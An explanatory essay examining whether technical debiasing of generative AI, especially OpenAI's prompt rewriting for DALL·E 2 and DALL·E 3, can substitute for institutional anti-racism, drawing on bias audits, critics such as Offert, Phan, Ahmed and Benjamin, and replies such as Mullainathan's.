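# Can technical debiasing of generative AI replace institutional anti-racism?

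## Biased outputs, technical fixes and institutional racism

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other media in response to a request, called a prompt. Such models became widely used after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and researchers have since found racial patterns in much of their output, from pictures of "a person" who is nearly always white to housing advice that varies with the buyer's race. Companies have responded with technical debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training, prompts or outputs to reduce differences or stereotypes between groups. Institutional anti-racism seeks to change the rules, power, accountability and resources of organisations. Critics, including the scholars Fabian Offert and Thao Phan, argue that quick technical fixes mainly protect firms and leave the causes of racial inequality in place. Defenders reply that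 a fix can reduce harm whatever the motive behind it. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using "harm", "racism" and "replace" in different senses.

### From training data to an answer

Developers train a generative model on examples rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers first gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes an error, for instance in predicting the next word of a passage, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections. This takes weeks or months on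 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has learned the patterns in its data.

Those regularities include the slant of the training data. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), notes that these data disproportionately represent English-speaking and Western cultures. A network that reproduces this slant scores well on the measure used in pre-training.

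In post-training, developers then shape how the model answers by training it further on selected examples. They often ask people to rate its responses, then reward the answers that raters prefer and penalise the others. Lastly, they build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Many products also include filters that block harmful requests or responses.

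A user's prompt does not ordinarily change the model. The model calculates a response from connections fixed during training, with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce quite different results each time. A single picture therefore reveals very little about bias, which shows only in the pattern across many results. If a prompt does not state a person's race, an image generator must still give that person some skin colour, and the result is its default output.

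A developer who dislikes the pattern can intervene at four points:

1. The data. Developers can filter out racist text, or add images and writing from groups that the collection under-represents.
2. Training. They can change how the network learns, or reward fairer answers in post-training.
3. The prompt. Software can alter the user's request before the model acts on it, for example by adding a racial or gender term to a request for a picture.
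4. The output. A filter can check what the model has produced, then block or correct it before the user sees it.

*Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, sorts debiasing methods in much the same way, but it groups prompts with data and treats changes to the model's calculations during a response as a separate stage.

Changing the data or the training alters the model itself, while changing the prompt or the output leaves it as it was. A firm can therefore add a prompt or output fix to a product already on sale, and remove it just as easily. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), judges that output methods deal accurately with certain kinds of biased information but often slow the response considerably. According to the survey, methods that consult an outside knowledge base may also import its errors. Filters that look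 for offending words examine only one response at a time, so they would miss a pattern across responses, such as a thousand portraits that all show white people.

### Representational and allocative harm

A model can treat two groups differently without causing harm. In *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) imagine a model that prioritizes older adults and young children for flu shots, which is a sensible bias by age. They reserve the word "harm" for outputs that have bad consequences for a person or group, and they adopt the distinction between representational and allocative harm that Solon Barocas and colleagues proposed in 2017. Representational harm comes from unfair depictions of people, including stereotypes and the erasure of whole groups. Allocative harm occurs when people lose opportunities or resources, such as jobs or housing, because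 of who they are.

The portraits are a case of representational harm. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with four prompts that specify nothing about the subject: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic" added. He ran every prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 images, and used software to classify the faces and to measure skin tone after correcting for lighting. More than 96% of the outputs from both models depicted white people. Gemini favoured women and GPT favoured men, so models with the same racial default can have different defaults for other traits. Software that assigns a race to an invented face will make some mistakes, but hardly enough to explain the 96% figure. The audit cannot establish how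 much the pictures harm people who see them.

Housing offers the clearer example of allocative harm. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits steering, the practice of guiding buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York to buyers described as Black, Hispanic or white, or with no race given. They then tested whether a model recommended a zip code more often to buyers of a given group when that group made up a larger share of its residents. When the prompts differed only in race, at least one model in each city directed Black buyers towards areas where their own group predominated, and at least one did the same for white buyers. The same pattern appeared for Hispanic buyers in Chicago, Los Angeles and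 New York.

Adding a stated preference, such as a short commute or a "walkable" area, typically increased the number of models that steered. The models seem to have interpreted the same preference differently depending on who stated it. But the effect varied considerably by model, city and group, and newer versions have since replaced the tested models. The researchers, who work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, measured the models' advice and did not study real families renting or buying homes. The audit shows a plausible route to allocative harm now that people can search property listings from inside a chatbot.

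Representational and allocative harm are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies a model's worse performance for some users as representational harm, whereas *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a third category that can contribute to both of the others. The 2023 survey also notes that representational harm can perpetuate allocative harm. For instance, advertisements that show only white families in a new housing development might discourage other buyers from enquiring. A firm that corrects its images may therefore also help make the distribution of housing fairer, but showing this would require evidence beyond the more varied images themselves.

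### Institutional racism and the measures against it

The phrase "institutional racism" entered American debate through *Black Power* (Ture and Hamilton, 1967), by the activist Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. When white terrorists bombed a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, and killed children, they write, it was an act of individual racism that most of society deplored. By their account, five hundred Black babies also died in the city every year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities, which they call institutional racism. They argue that this kind of racism attracts far less condemnation because it originates in "the operation of established and respected forces in the society". It is also subtler and harder to trace to particular people.

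Their general definition of racism refers to decisions made "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", which seems to require intent. The Birmingham example does not really require it, because the infants would still die if hospitals, landlords and city departments each followed their ordinary routines.

Britain's best-known definition of institutional racism came three decades later, from a public inquiry into how the London police had handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The definition in the inquiry's report, *The Stephen Lawrence Inquiry* (Macpherson, 1999), does not require intent. In the passage reproduced in *Social Research and the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry* (Solomos, 1999), the report defines institutional racism as the "collective failure of an organisation" to serve people properly and professionally because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin.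 It can be detected in processes, attitudes and behaviour that amount to discrimination through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping".

These definitions lead to different judgements of an AI company. By Macpherson's standard, a firm whose chatbot gives Black home-seekers worse advice could itself be institutionally racist, even if none of its staff were prejudiced, and reforming its processes until the advice improved would largely remedy this. For Ture and Hamilton, the chatbot would be one more part of a housing system that already keeps Black people in bad housing, and correcting it would leave that system in place. Both accounts nonetheless fit a working definition of institutional racism as racial disadvantage that an organisation's rules and routines produce, whether or not anyone intends it.

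Software can be one of those routines. Ghosh and Wilson cite a system that Los Angeles County used to score how vulnerable homeless people were, and so how urgently they needed permanent housing. It systematically rated white adults as more vulnerable than Black or Latino adults. They argue that deleting race from the data would not have solved the problem, because race had already shaped people's opportunities and therefore their records.

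Institutional anti-racism includes several kinds of measures. Some change rules, as the Fair Housing Act did when it outlawed steering. Others hold people accountable for breaking them. Fair housing groups send out pairs of testers who differ in race but have similar needs, and compare what an estate agent offers each of them. Ture and Hamilton wanted building inspectors who would stop ignoring absentee slumlords' violations. Ture and Hamilton put the most weight on measures that shift power, by which they meant Black parents controlling the schools in their own communities, new institutions where the old ones would not change, and an effective share in decisions. Other measures provide resources, such as the food, shelter and medical care that Birmingham's infants lacked. Inside a technology company, similar measures would include outside auditors with the right to publish, a say for affected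 communities in whether a product launches, changes in hiring and promotion, and compensation for people whom a product has harmed.

Some measures are both institutional and technical. A regulator who orders a firm to test its chatbot for steering and correct it uses an institutional measure to get a technical fix. Treating the two as rivals makes little sense here, since the fix would not exist without the order.

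### Two meanings of "substitute"

The claim that debiasing can replace institutional reform may be a claim about effects. Testing it then means asking how much the reform would still reduce harm with the technical fix in place. If the reform would achieve nothing more, the fix is a full substitute. If it would reduce harm, but by less than it would have without the fix, the fix is a partial substitute. If it would reduce harm by more with the fix than without it, the two are complements.

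Suppose, hypothetically, that steering prevents 100 Black families in a city from getting a suitable home each year, 20 through chatbots and 80 through estate agents. Perfectly debiasing the chatbots would help 20 families. A programme of paired testing and fines that halved steering everywhere would help 50 on its own, but only 40 if the chatbots had already been fixed, so debiasing would replace a fifth of the programme's effect. If the programme covered only chatbots, it would help 10 families on its own and none after a perfect fix, so debiasing would replace it completely for as long as the fix lasted. Whether debiasing can substitute for a reform therefore depends heavily on which reform is meant and how much of the harm passes through the model.

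This comparison assumes that the reform would happen with or without the technical fix. But a fix might make reform less likely by persuading people that the problem has gone, even though the fix cannot replace reform.

The other meaning concerns responsibility, or whether the fix fulfils what the firm owes. The answer can differ from the answer about effects. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot has been steering home buyers for two years and quietly corrects it. The harm stops, and there may be nothing left for an institutional measure to do for the chatbot's future users. But the families who followed the old advice still live where it sent them, and nobody has told them about the fault. Most people would say that the company owes them something. Conversely, a firm that corrects its product, discloses the fault and compensates the people affected may have done all it owes even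 if the city remains as segregated as before, because the firm did not create the segregation and could not undo it alone.

People disagree about how far a company's duties extend. Ture and Hamilton criticized "respectable" people who would never bomb a church but continued to support the institutions that kept Black people poor. By that reasoning, a company that profits from a segregated housing market must do more than make its outputs unbiased. On a narrower view, closer to ordinary liability law, it is responsible only for the harm its own product adds.

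How much a firm's motive matters depends on which meaning is used. A firm that makes a correction to protect its share price removes as much steering as one that makes the same correction out of conviction. Motive therefore influences effects only indirectly, through how thorough the fix is and how long the firm keeps it. It bears more directly on responsibility, at least for anyone who thinks a firm owes the people it harmed an acknowledgement that it wronged them.

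### What researchers have studied

The technical literature does not settle the question about effects, partly because it focuses on gender more than race. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years in four leading venues for research on language technology, machine learning and fairness. Of these, 151 address gender, and 58 address nothing else. Only 57, about 30%, deal with race or ethnicity, followed by age with 39, religion with 36 and nationality with 25. Researchers most often explain the focus on gender as a matter of convenience, since large datasets with gender labels already exist. Some suggest that a method that works for gender should also work for race, which is a considerable assumption given how differently the two have shaped where people live and what they own.

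The review also found that 155 of the 189 papers do not define bias beyond giving examples or a mathematical measure. Although 163 papers offer a new debiasing method or benchmark, only 20 explain how the findings might be used in a real system. Such research can show that a method lowers a bias score, but it provides much less evidence on whether the lower score changes who gets a flat or a job. That evidence is needed to compare debiasing with institutional reform.

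*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 papers on language technology that mention race. It found that racial bias occurs at every stage of building a model and that researchers treated race as a niche topic. Most of the papers handled race as a fixed label with one correct value per person, which, according to the survey, can reinforce differences that historical racism produced. The voices of historically marginalised people were nearly absent from the literature.

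Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge gaps in their count. They searched titles and abstracts for a short list of words, and so missed a well-known study of image generators in South Asia whose title contains none of them. They left out the main conference on human-computer interaction and most work available only as preprints, and they stopped collecting in January 2025. Their figure of 20 also reflects only what the papers contain, so a company may have adopted some of the other methods without any paper recording it.

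## The argument that quick fixes protect firms

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique that made its image generator, DALL·E 2, show more varied people. Users soon worked out that OpenAI was adding words such as "black" and "female" to some of their prompts. Offert and Phan centre their case against quick fixes on this episode, first in a short preprint, *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022), and then in a longer journal article with the same title (Offert and Phan, 2024). In both they complain that "doing" anti-racism has come to mean deploying technical fixes "to mitigate personal discomfort, or more importantly, potential commercial loss".

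### Whiteness, the model and the user

Calling an output biased usually implies an error or a gap, such as too few photographs of Black executives in the training data. Offert and Phan think this misdescribes DALL·E 2, which in their view accurately reproduced a long-standing preference for white faces among museums, stock-photo agencies and photo-sharing sites. They therefore call the problem whiteness. Following the Australian scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson, they define whiteness as the standard against which other groups count as different, and the principle behind hierarchies of racial domination. Developers rarely use the word in their published accounts of a model's risks, and Offert and Phan suggest that people say "bias" when "whiteness" is too uncomfortable.

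Whether DALL·E 2 was accurate depends on what its pictures are compared with. A model that draws nearly every chief executive as a white man could match stock photography quite well and still misrepresent the people who hold such jobs. Offert and Phan do not compare the model's pictures with its training images, so their claim about accuracy is plausible but untested. Whether the model is called accurate still matters in practice, because developers can fix a shortage of images by supplying the missing ones, but extra images may do much less if the model has faithfully learned a culture that treats white people as the norm.

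Offert and Phan also locate the problem in the model, not only in its data. DALL·E 2 relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP converts each picture or text into a list of 512 numbers that work like coordinates, so two pictures of tomatoes end up close to each other and to the word "tomato". Offert and Phan call this semantic compression, because the numbers preserve what a picture is about but discard most of its visual detail. They argue that a concept such as race is spread across these numbers and then reappears in the finished pictures, with white people still the default.

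The newest datasets are far too big to check the way critics checked older ones, by browsing folders of images for racist labels or missing groups. Researchers who examined LAION, a family of very large public image datasets, had to search it with a tool that ran on the CLIP model, so the model shaped what they could find. Offert and Phan also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2021 that a model's design can contribute to harm beyond passing on the faults of its data.

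This is somewhat at odds with the claim about accuracy, because if DALL·E 2 faithfully reproduced Western visual culture, its design added nothing to the whiteness of the results. Offert and Phan could reply that they care more about the form whiteness takes inside a model than about the amount. But they do not test how much improving the data would achieve, so that question would remain open.

OpenAI's technique altered users' prompts and left the data and the model unchanged. Offert and Phan conclude that the company fixed the user, since its software treated the request as the faulty part. They read this as a sign of how developers regard large models. The makers of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, said that their model compressed "the visual information of humanity" into a single file. If a model supposedly contains all of visual culture, it needs no correction, so developers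 correct the user instead. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI did this openly, as ChatGPT rewrote the prompt and showed the user the new version.

A more mundane explanation is that retraining a large model is expensive, while changing a prompt costs almost nothing. Offert and Phan have no evidence from inside OpenAI to show which explanation is right, but their narrower observation, that the model itself stayed the same, holds in either case. They also acknowledge that someone comparing images from before and after the announcement would have seen "a concrete improvement".

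Offert and Phan's final example is Google's Gemini, whose altered prompts led to pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024. They call this an undercorrection, rather than the overcorrection many people saw, because such pictures erase the historical injustices that made people want a correction.

### Changing the image of an institution

Offert and Phan describe OpenAI's remedy as "arguably" a self-serving kind of anti-racism that lets business go on as usual. They take this idea from Sara Ahmed, a scholar of race. She interviewed 21 diversity practitioners for *On Being Included* (Ahmed, 2012), a study of universities. Most of the interviews took place soon after British law began to require public institutions to have race equality policies.

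*Walls of Whiteness* (Ahmed, 2014), an essay drawing on that research, describes an elite university whose human resources department paid for a study of how outsiders saw the university. They saw it as white, and the university responded by putting more people of colour in its prospectus. This changed its image but left the organisation white, and Ahmed argues that the new image could even help to keep it that way. At a university where she worked, the vice-chancellor treated a good rating for the race equality policy as proof that "We are good at race equality".

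In *How Not to Do Things with Words*, Ahmed (2016) calls such commitments non-performative, meaning that an institution can make them without bringing about what they name. One practitioner told her about a university council that decided every panel member must have diversity training. Colleagues kept insisting that three trained members were enough. When the practitioner offered to show them the minutes, they looked at her as if she were saying something stupid.

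Debiasing an image generator is most like the race equality policy, because a firm can present the technique as evidence that it has dealt with race, as OpenAI did when it published favourable test results alongside its announcement. The prospectus is a weaker parallel. It gave a misleading picture of the university that printed it, whereas a generated portrait of a Black lawyer does not show who works at OpenAI and so cannot disguise the company's staffing as directly.

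Ahmed's interviews show that this happens in universities, but not how often. She does not want institutions to give up. Instead, she writes that "we need to keep asking what we are doing", a statement highlighted by a reviewer whom the publisher of *On Being Included* quotes. She also finds empty commitments useful, because once an organisation has said what it is doing, its staff can show that it is not doing it. DALL·E 2's users did something similar when they exposed OpenAI's technique on the day the company announced it.

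### Who defines the problem

Other critics worry less about prompts than about what follows once everyone agrees to call the problem "bias". Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, helped to set that agenda in 1996, when she and Batya Friedman proposed freedom from bias as a criterion for judging computer systems. But in a 2018 article with Julia Powles, she called the attempt to solve bias a "seductive diversion". Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, summarise the worry that correcting a system distracts people from asking whether anyone should build or use it at all. A city might, for example, spend a year making police face recognition equally accurate for every race without debating whether the police should scan crowds.

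Edenberg and Wood add that the word "bias" can help firms avoid accountability. Some researchers define bias as any deviation from a standard, which covers harmless statistical adjustments as well as racial discrimination. Bias in that broad sense will never disappear, so people who resist change can dismiss demands for unbiased algorithms as naive and impossible to meet. Talk of "justice" carries a similar risk, because firms can cite the endless disagreement about what justice requires as a reason to wait. So does talk of "whiteness", which is at least as open to dispute. Edenberg and Wood would start from clear cases such as racial discrimination, which any reasonable theory of justice must condemn.

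The sociologist Ruha Benjamin is more suspicious of the fixes themselves. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she coined the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. It refers to technologies that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than earlier forms of discrimination. Hannah Robbins Hopkins notes in a review of the book that these technologies include designs that "aim to fix racial bias but end up doing the opposite".

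In a lecture reported by the University of Rhode Island (2024), Benjamin said that her grandmother's generation would have seen a whites-only sign at the hospital, whereas she can walk through the front door and never learn that an algorithm is giving Black patients less care. She also compared an Amazon advertisement, in which a Black woman imagines the voice assistant Alexa as the actor Michael B. Jordan, with a news photograph of a Black woman protesting about conditions at Amazon. She asked whether the protester's idea of inclusive technology would be "sexy Black Alexa" or a change to the algorithms that set the pace of her work. Changing those algorithms would also be a software change, but it would cost Amazon far more than an advertisement does.

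Balayn and Gürses (2021) apply the argument to law in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the civil liberties group European Digital Rights (EDRi). They examined European Union policy documents on AI and found that policymakers saw debiasing datasets as the best answer to discrimination. They object that this moves political problems "into the domain of design dominated by commercial actors", where companies decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough.

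One of their worked examples shows how much room that leaves. A model scores 300 women and 500 men on how likely they are to repay a loan, and everyone above a threshold gets one. Loans go to 150 women (50%) and 300 men (60%), so the women's approval rate is 0.83 times the men's. A developer can raise this ratio to 1 by refusing loans to 50 randomly chosen men with borderline scores. The measure then indicates perfect parity, although no more women have loans than before. Approving 30 more women would also have raised the ratio to 1. The choice between these remedies determines who bears the burden, and a rule that requires only "debiased" results leaves that choice to the company. The example concerns gender and a scoring system, but a firm has similar discretion when it decides how often to add "Black" to a prompt.

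### Four claims

These writers are making at least four claims, which later evidence could support or undermine separately.

Offert and Phan argue that firms adopt quick fixes to protect themselves. They rely mostly on timing, since OpenAI introduced its technique around when it turned DALL·E 2 into a commercial product. But a well-intentioned company would also want to correct a product before selling it widely. Internal documents showing that OpenAI weighed the fix against bad publicity would be better evidence, as would a pattern of firms correcting faults that journalists expose while neglecting equally serious ones that get no attention. A firm that kept a fix despite losing customers over it would be a counterexample.

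The claim about depth is that fixes leave the model's associations in place. This is true of prompt rewriting, which changes the prompt and not the model. For changes to data or post-training, researchers can test the claim by approaching race indirectly, for example through dialect, or by using prompts that the developers did not anticipate. If the old pattern comes back, the fix was shallow, but if it does not return across many kinds of prompt, the claim fails for that method.

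The claim that fixes make racism harder to see could apply to the public or to auditors. People who see pictures of judges and surgeons of different races might overestimate how equal those professions are, and an experiment could measure whether they do. Auditors might pass a product whose underlying model still discriminates. The claim would look weak if viewers' beliefs about inequality stayed accurate, or if companies let outsiders test their models with the fix switched off.

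Displacement means that a fix takes the place of institutional reform. According to the publisher's summary of *On Being Included*, Ahmed thinks institutions often substitute a commitment to diversity for a commitment to actual change. The displacement claim is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the fix. Evidence for it would include a regulator dropping an inquiry after a company patched its product, or voters losing interest in reform after hearing that engineers had solved the problem. The claim would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if exposing and correcting biased systems tended to produce new rules. Offert and Phan barely argue for the claim. They end by recommending better ways to study the inside of models and propose no institutional reform.

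### What the replies answer

A self-interested fix can still work, and much regulation relies on giving organisations selfish reasons to behave well. This almost fully answers the claim about motive, because the pictures improved even if everything Offert and Phan say about OpenAI's reasons is true.

The argument overlooks that a firm's motive may predict which faults it corrects. Customers notice immediately when every lawyer in the generated pictures is white, but someone has to compare the answers given to buyers of different races to notice that housing advice varies with race. A company that cares mainly about its reputation would probably fix the pictures first, even if the housing advice does more harm.

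In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) offers a defence that bears on depth and concealment. He compares two of his own studies. In the older one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried a distinctively Black name. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls for interview. In the newer study, he and three colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help. The algorithm had affected roughly a hundred million people. It used the cost of patients' past care to measure how sick they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Removing the distortion would more than double the number of Black patients who received extra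 help.

The résumé study took months of faxing and waiting for employers to call back, and its average result could not prove that any particular firm had discriminated. With the algorithm, the researchers could in effect ask about individual patients hundreds of thousands of times and chart the racial differences. The algorithm's bias was also simpler to repair than that of hiring managers, for which nobody has a comparable fix. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would remove the bias, and many health systems accepted an offer of free help.

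This is a good answer to the claim about concealment for systems that outsiders can inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise argue that, with the right safeguards, algorithms can make it "far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred". The health algorithm is also a counterexample to the claim about depth, because its repair changed what the algorithm predicted rather than adjusting the results afterwards.

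Generative models are harder to study and correct than the health algorithm. Engineers could replace that algorithm's single target, cost, with another, but an image generator that draws lawyers as white has no single target to replace. The researchers also had the health algorithm's data. When a company secretly rewrites prompts, outside testers see only the combined result and cannot tell what the model would have drawn from the original prompt. DALL·E 3 partly solved this problem by showing the rewritten prompt.

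Mullainathan's defence of technical repair depends on a new institution to make the repairs reliable. He wants companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine them. The United States had no such regulation when he wrote. He also says that better algorithms "won't resolve the deep, structural bias" in American society.

Mullainathan also compares software with people, but the dispute is about institutions. Changing a manager's attitudes may well be harder than changing code, but institutional reform does not have to change anyone's attitudes. An employer can remove names from job applications, and a regulator can fine a company for unequal results. Neither of his studies tests whether rules like these are harder to change than software.

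In *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), Benjamin discussed the same health algorithm and praised the study for tracing the harm to a seemingly harmless choice of what to predict. But she objected to the idea that Black patients "cost less", since in her view institutions value them less. Repairing the algorithm would get more of them extra help but would not change how institutions value them. Mullainathan would probably agree about the facts, but Benjamin worries that talk of the algorithm's bias could overshadow the discrimination behind it.

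The usual answer to that worry is that technical and institutional measures can be combined, and few of the critics deny this. According to Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023), Benjamin herself thinks technology can play a role if people also take "the social infrastructure" seriously. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, a summary of Balayn and Gürses's report, accepts debiasing for narrow uses, with independent audits and limits on companies' discretion.

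So this reply refutes a position that hardly anyone holds. The displacement claim is about what organisations do with limited money and attention once they have a fix to point to, and the possibility of doing both does not settle that. Nor does it settle Powles and Nissenbaum's concern about whether to build a system at all. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between "bias-fixers", a camp that included most of the big technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Better regulation of the fixes would not satisfy the bias-blockers, because they think the systems being fixed should not exist.

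Benjamin points out that Facebook kept approving housing advertisements that excluded African Americans, although federal law sought to prevent housing discrimination and the company's own policies forbade such exclusions. This is also a problem for critics of quick fixes, because a reform that nobody enforces may achieve even less than a shallow fix.

### The objection that fixes impose a view of society

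Some people have nearly the opposite objection to diversity edits, that companies are correcting too much. In an example Offert and Phan reproduce, ChatGPT turned a request for "a lawyer" into one for a "young East Asian male lawyer". Changes like this follow somebody's opinion of how society should look, which the user may not share.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a broader version of this complaint in an op-ed about automated decisions, under a headline saying that debiasing "actually means adding bias". *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), a blog post about the op-ed, quotes him as calling the algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". The health algorithm refutes that, since an ordinary choice of what to predict led it to underrate Black patients' needs. But the headline is right in a statistical sense, because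 adding racial terms to prompts moves the pictures away from the pattern in the data. Edenberg and Wood discuss scholars who accept that debiasing adds statistical bias and defend it, arguing that a statistical bias can sometimes counteract a moral one.

The objection is harder to dismiss for image generators, because a company that wants pictures of lawyers to be more varied has to decide how varied. OpenAI said it wanted to reflect the world's population, but it could have chosen the population of the user's country, the lawyers who practise there or an equal number from each group, and each choice would have produced different pictures. If a company leaves prompts alone, the mix depends on the photographs in the training data, which nobody selected to represent society fairly. The objection therefore has more force against secret edits than against edits in general.

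The replies to Offert and Phan do not answer this complaint. A more effective fix imposes the company's view more thoroughly, and a regulator might only replace that view with its own. Telling users about the change and letting them undo it would address much of the complaint. Balayn and Gürses also dislike companies settling such matters by themselves, but they want public oversight, while Domingos would rather nobody adjusted the algorithms at all.

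## Adding racial and gender terms to image prompts

Prompt rewriting changes an image generator's default output by changing the words that reach the image model. When a user asks for "a firefighter", software checks whether the request describes a person and whether it already gives a race or gender. If it describes a person without those details, the software adds a term such as "Black" or "female" and sends the longer prompt to the image model, which handles the added word exactly like one the user typed.

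Companies also rewrite prompts for reasons unrelated to race. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for a banana, and a language model first expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. A company whose software already rewrites prompts can ask for more varied people by adding a few lines to the software's instructions.

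### The signs that exposed DALL·E 2

OpenAI introduced its version on 18 July 2022 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which described "a new technique" for prompts that mention a person but no race or gender. The announcement did not explain that the technique added words to prompts. Its only evidence was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

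That figure compares how often users said the pictures included diverse people before and after the change. It does not give the share of white people in the pictures at either time. A rise from 1% to 12% of users would fit the figure, as would a rise from 8% to 96%. A user could also truthfully say that a set of pictures "included" diverse people if only one person in it was not white, so the answers might change much more than the pictures did. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, the pictures or the number of users.

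The same day, the technology blogger Andy Baio worked out what the technique did. Offert and Phan recount that he typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "black". If software adds "black" to the end of that prompt, the model receives "a sign that spells black" and tries to draw it.

Other users got similar results. In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research described asking for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign and getting a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Coherent text rarely appears in generated pictures unless the prompt contains it, so the caption was unlikely to be a coincidence. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company did add a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts,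 "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to let the magazine run its own tests.

The signs showed which words the software added but not how often, so nobody could tell from them whether OpenAI was achieving the mix it said it wanted. The technique lasted at least 15 months. In October 2023, Offert and Phan asked DALL·E 2 for an image of a lawyer holding a sign and got garbled letters that they read as "East Asia".

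### Open rewriting in DALL·E 3

By then OpenAI had released DALL·E 3, which users reached through ChatGPT. The company was much more open about this model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a technical account of the model and its risks, people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions so that it wrote more varied descriptions of people. In the card's example, the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" consistently produced white veterinarians before the tuning and veterinarians of varied race and age afterwards.

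ChatGPT showed users the new prompt, so they no longer needed Baio's trick. The trick also stopped working, because ChatGPT changed a request for an empty sign into one for "a blank white sign".

OpenAI reported several side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. An added term could also change the appearance of the wrong person. One test used a prompt describing a woman of unspecified race playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Describing the man as Asian tended to make the woman look Asian too, but describing him as African did not change her appearance in the same way.

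The card also shows that OpenAI tested a more thorough fix than the one it launched. The company scored several set-ups on how closely they matched its ideal handling of prompts. ChatGPT with its original instructions scored 60.8. The tuned instructions raised this to 64.0, and adding a second language model, which rewrote the prompt again, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but the launched version achieved only about a fifth of the largest improvement OpenAI measured.

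### What rewriting can and cannot change

A simple calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the rule. Suppose that 90% of the people in a model's default pictures are white. Software adds a racial term to half of all prompts and draws the term evenly from five groups, one of which is white. The white share is then

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55, or 55%.

White people still make up 90% of the people in images from prompts the software leaves alone, compared with 20% in images from prompts it rewrites. Rewriting every prompt would lower the overall share to 20%, but the share would return to 90% as soon as the company removed the rewriting.

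This calculation assumes that the model always draws what the added term describes. If the model did so only 80% of the time and otherwise fell back on its default, the white share would be 62%. The calculation also assumes that the software recognises every prompt it should change, which DALL·E 3 did not do.

In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor found that the phrase "a group of" seemed to make ChatGPT add wording about diversity to image prompts. ChatGPT expanded "a group of rich people" into a description of "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but did not mention diversity when it expanded "rich people". Even with the diversity wording, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety. For "a successful person", none of the 20 expanded prompts mentioned race, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

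### Later tests of DALL·E 3

In *Autocompleting inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2025) repeated OpenAI's before-and-after demonstration of its fix. On 26 August 2024, six months after the outcry over Gemini's historical images, he generated "A portrait of a veterinarian" 40 times through ChatGPT. The results were racially homogeneous and resembled the white veterinarians OpenAI had shown from before the fix. He saw the same tendency with construction workers, sanitation workers and chief executives.

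Forty pictures are enough to rule out frequent rewriting of that prompt. If the software had added a racial term from the five groups above to just one prompt in ten, the chance of getting no term other than "white" in 40 attempts would be about 4%. But the test covers only one day, and Zajko calls his experiments a "poke" at the system rather than an audit. He says that without more openness from OpenAI, nobody can confirm whether the company had weakened its fix.

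OpenAI's later figures are consistent with his result. In March 2025 it compared DALL·E 3 with a new generator built into its GPT-4o model, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 90% of the individuals DALL·E 3 depicted looked white and, after rounding, 0% looked Black. If OpenAI was still rewriting prompts for diversity, the rewriting was having little effect.

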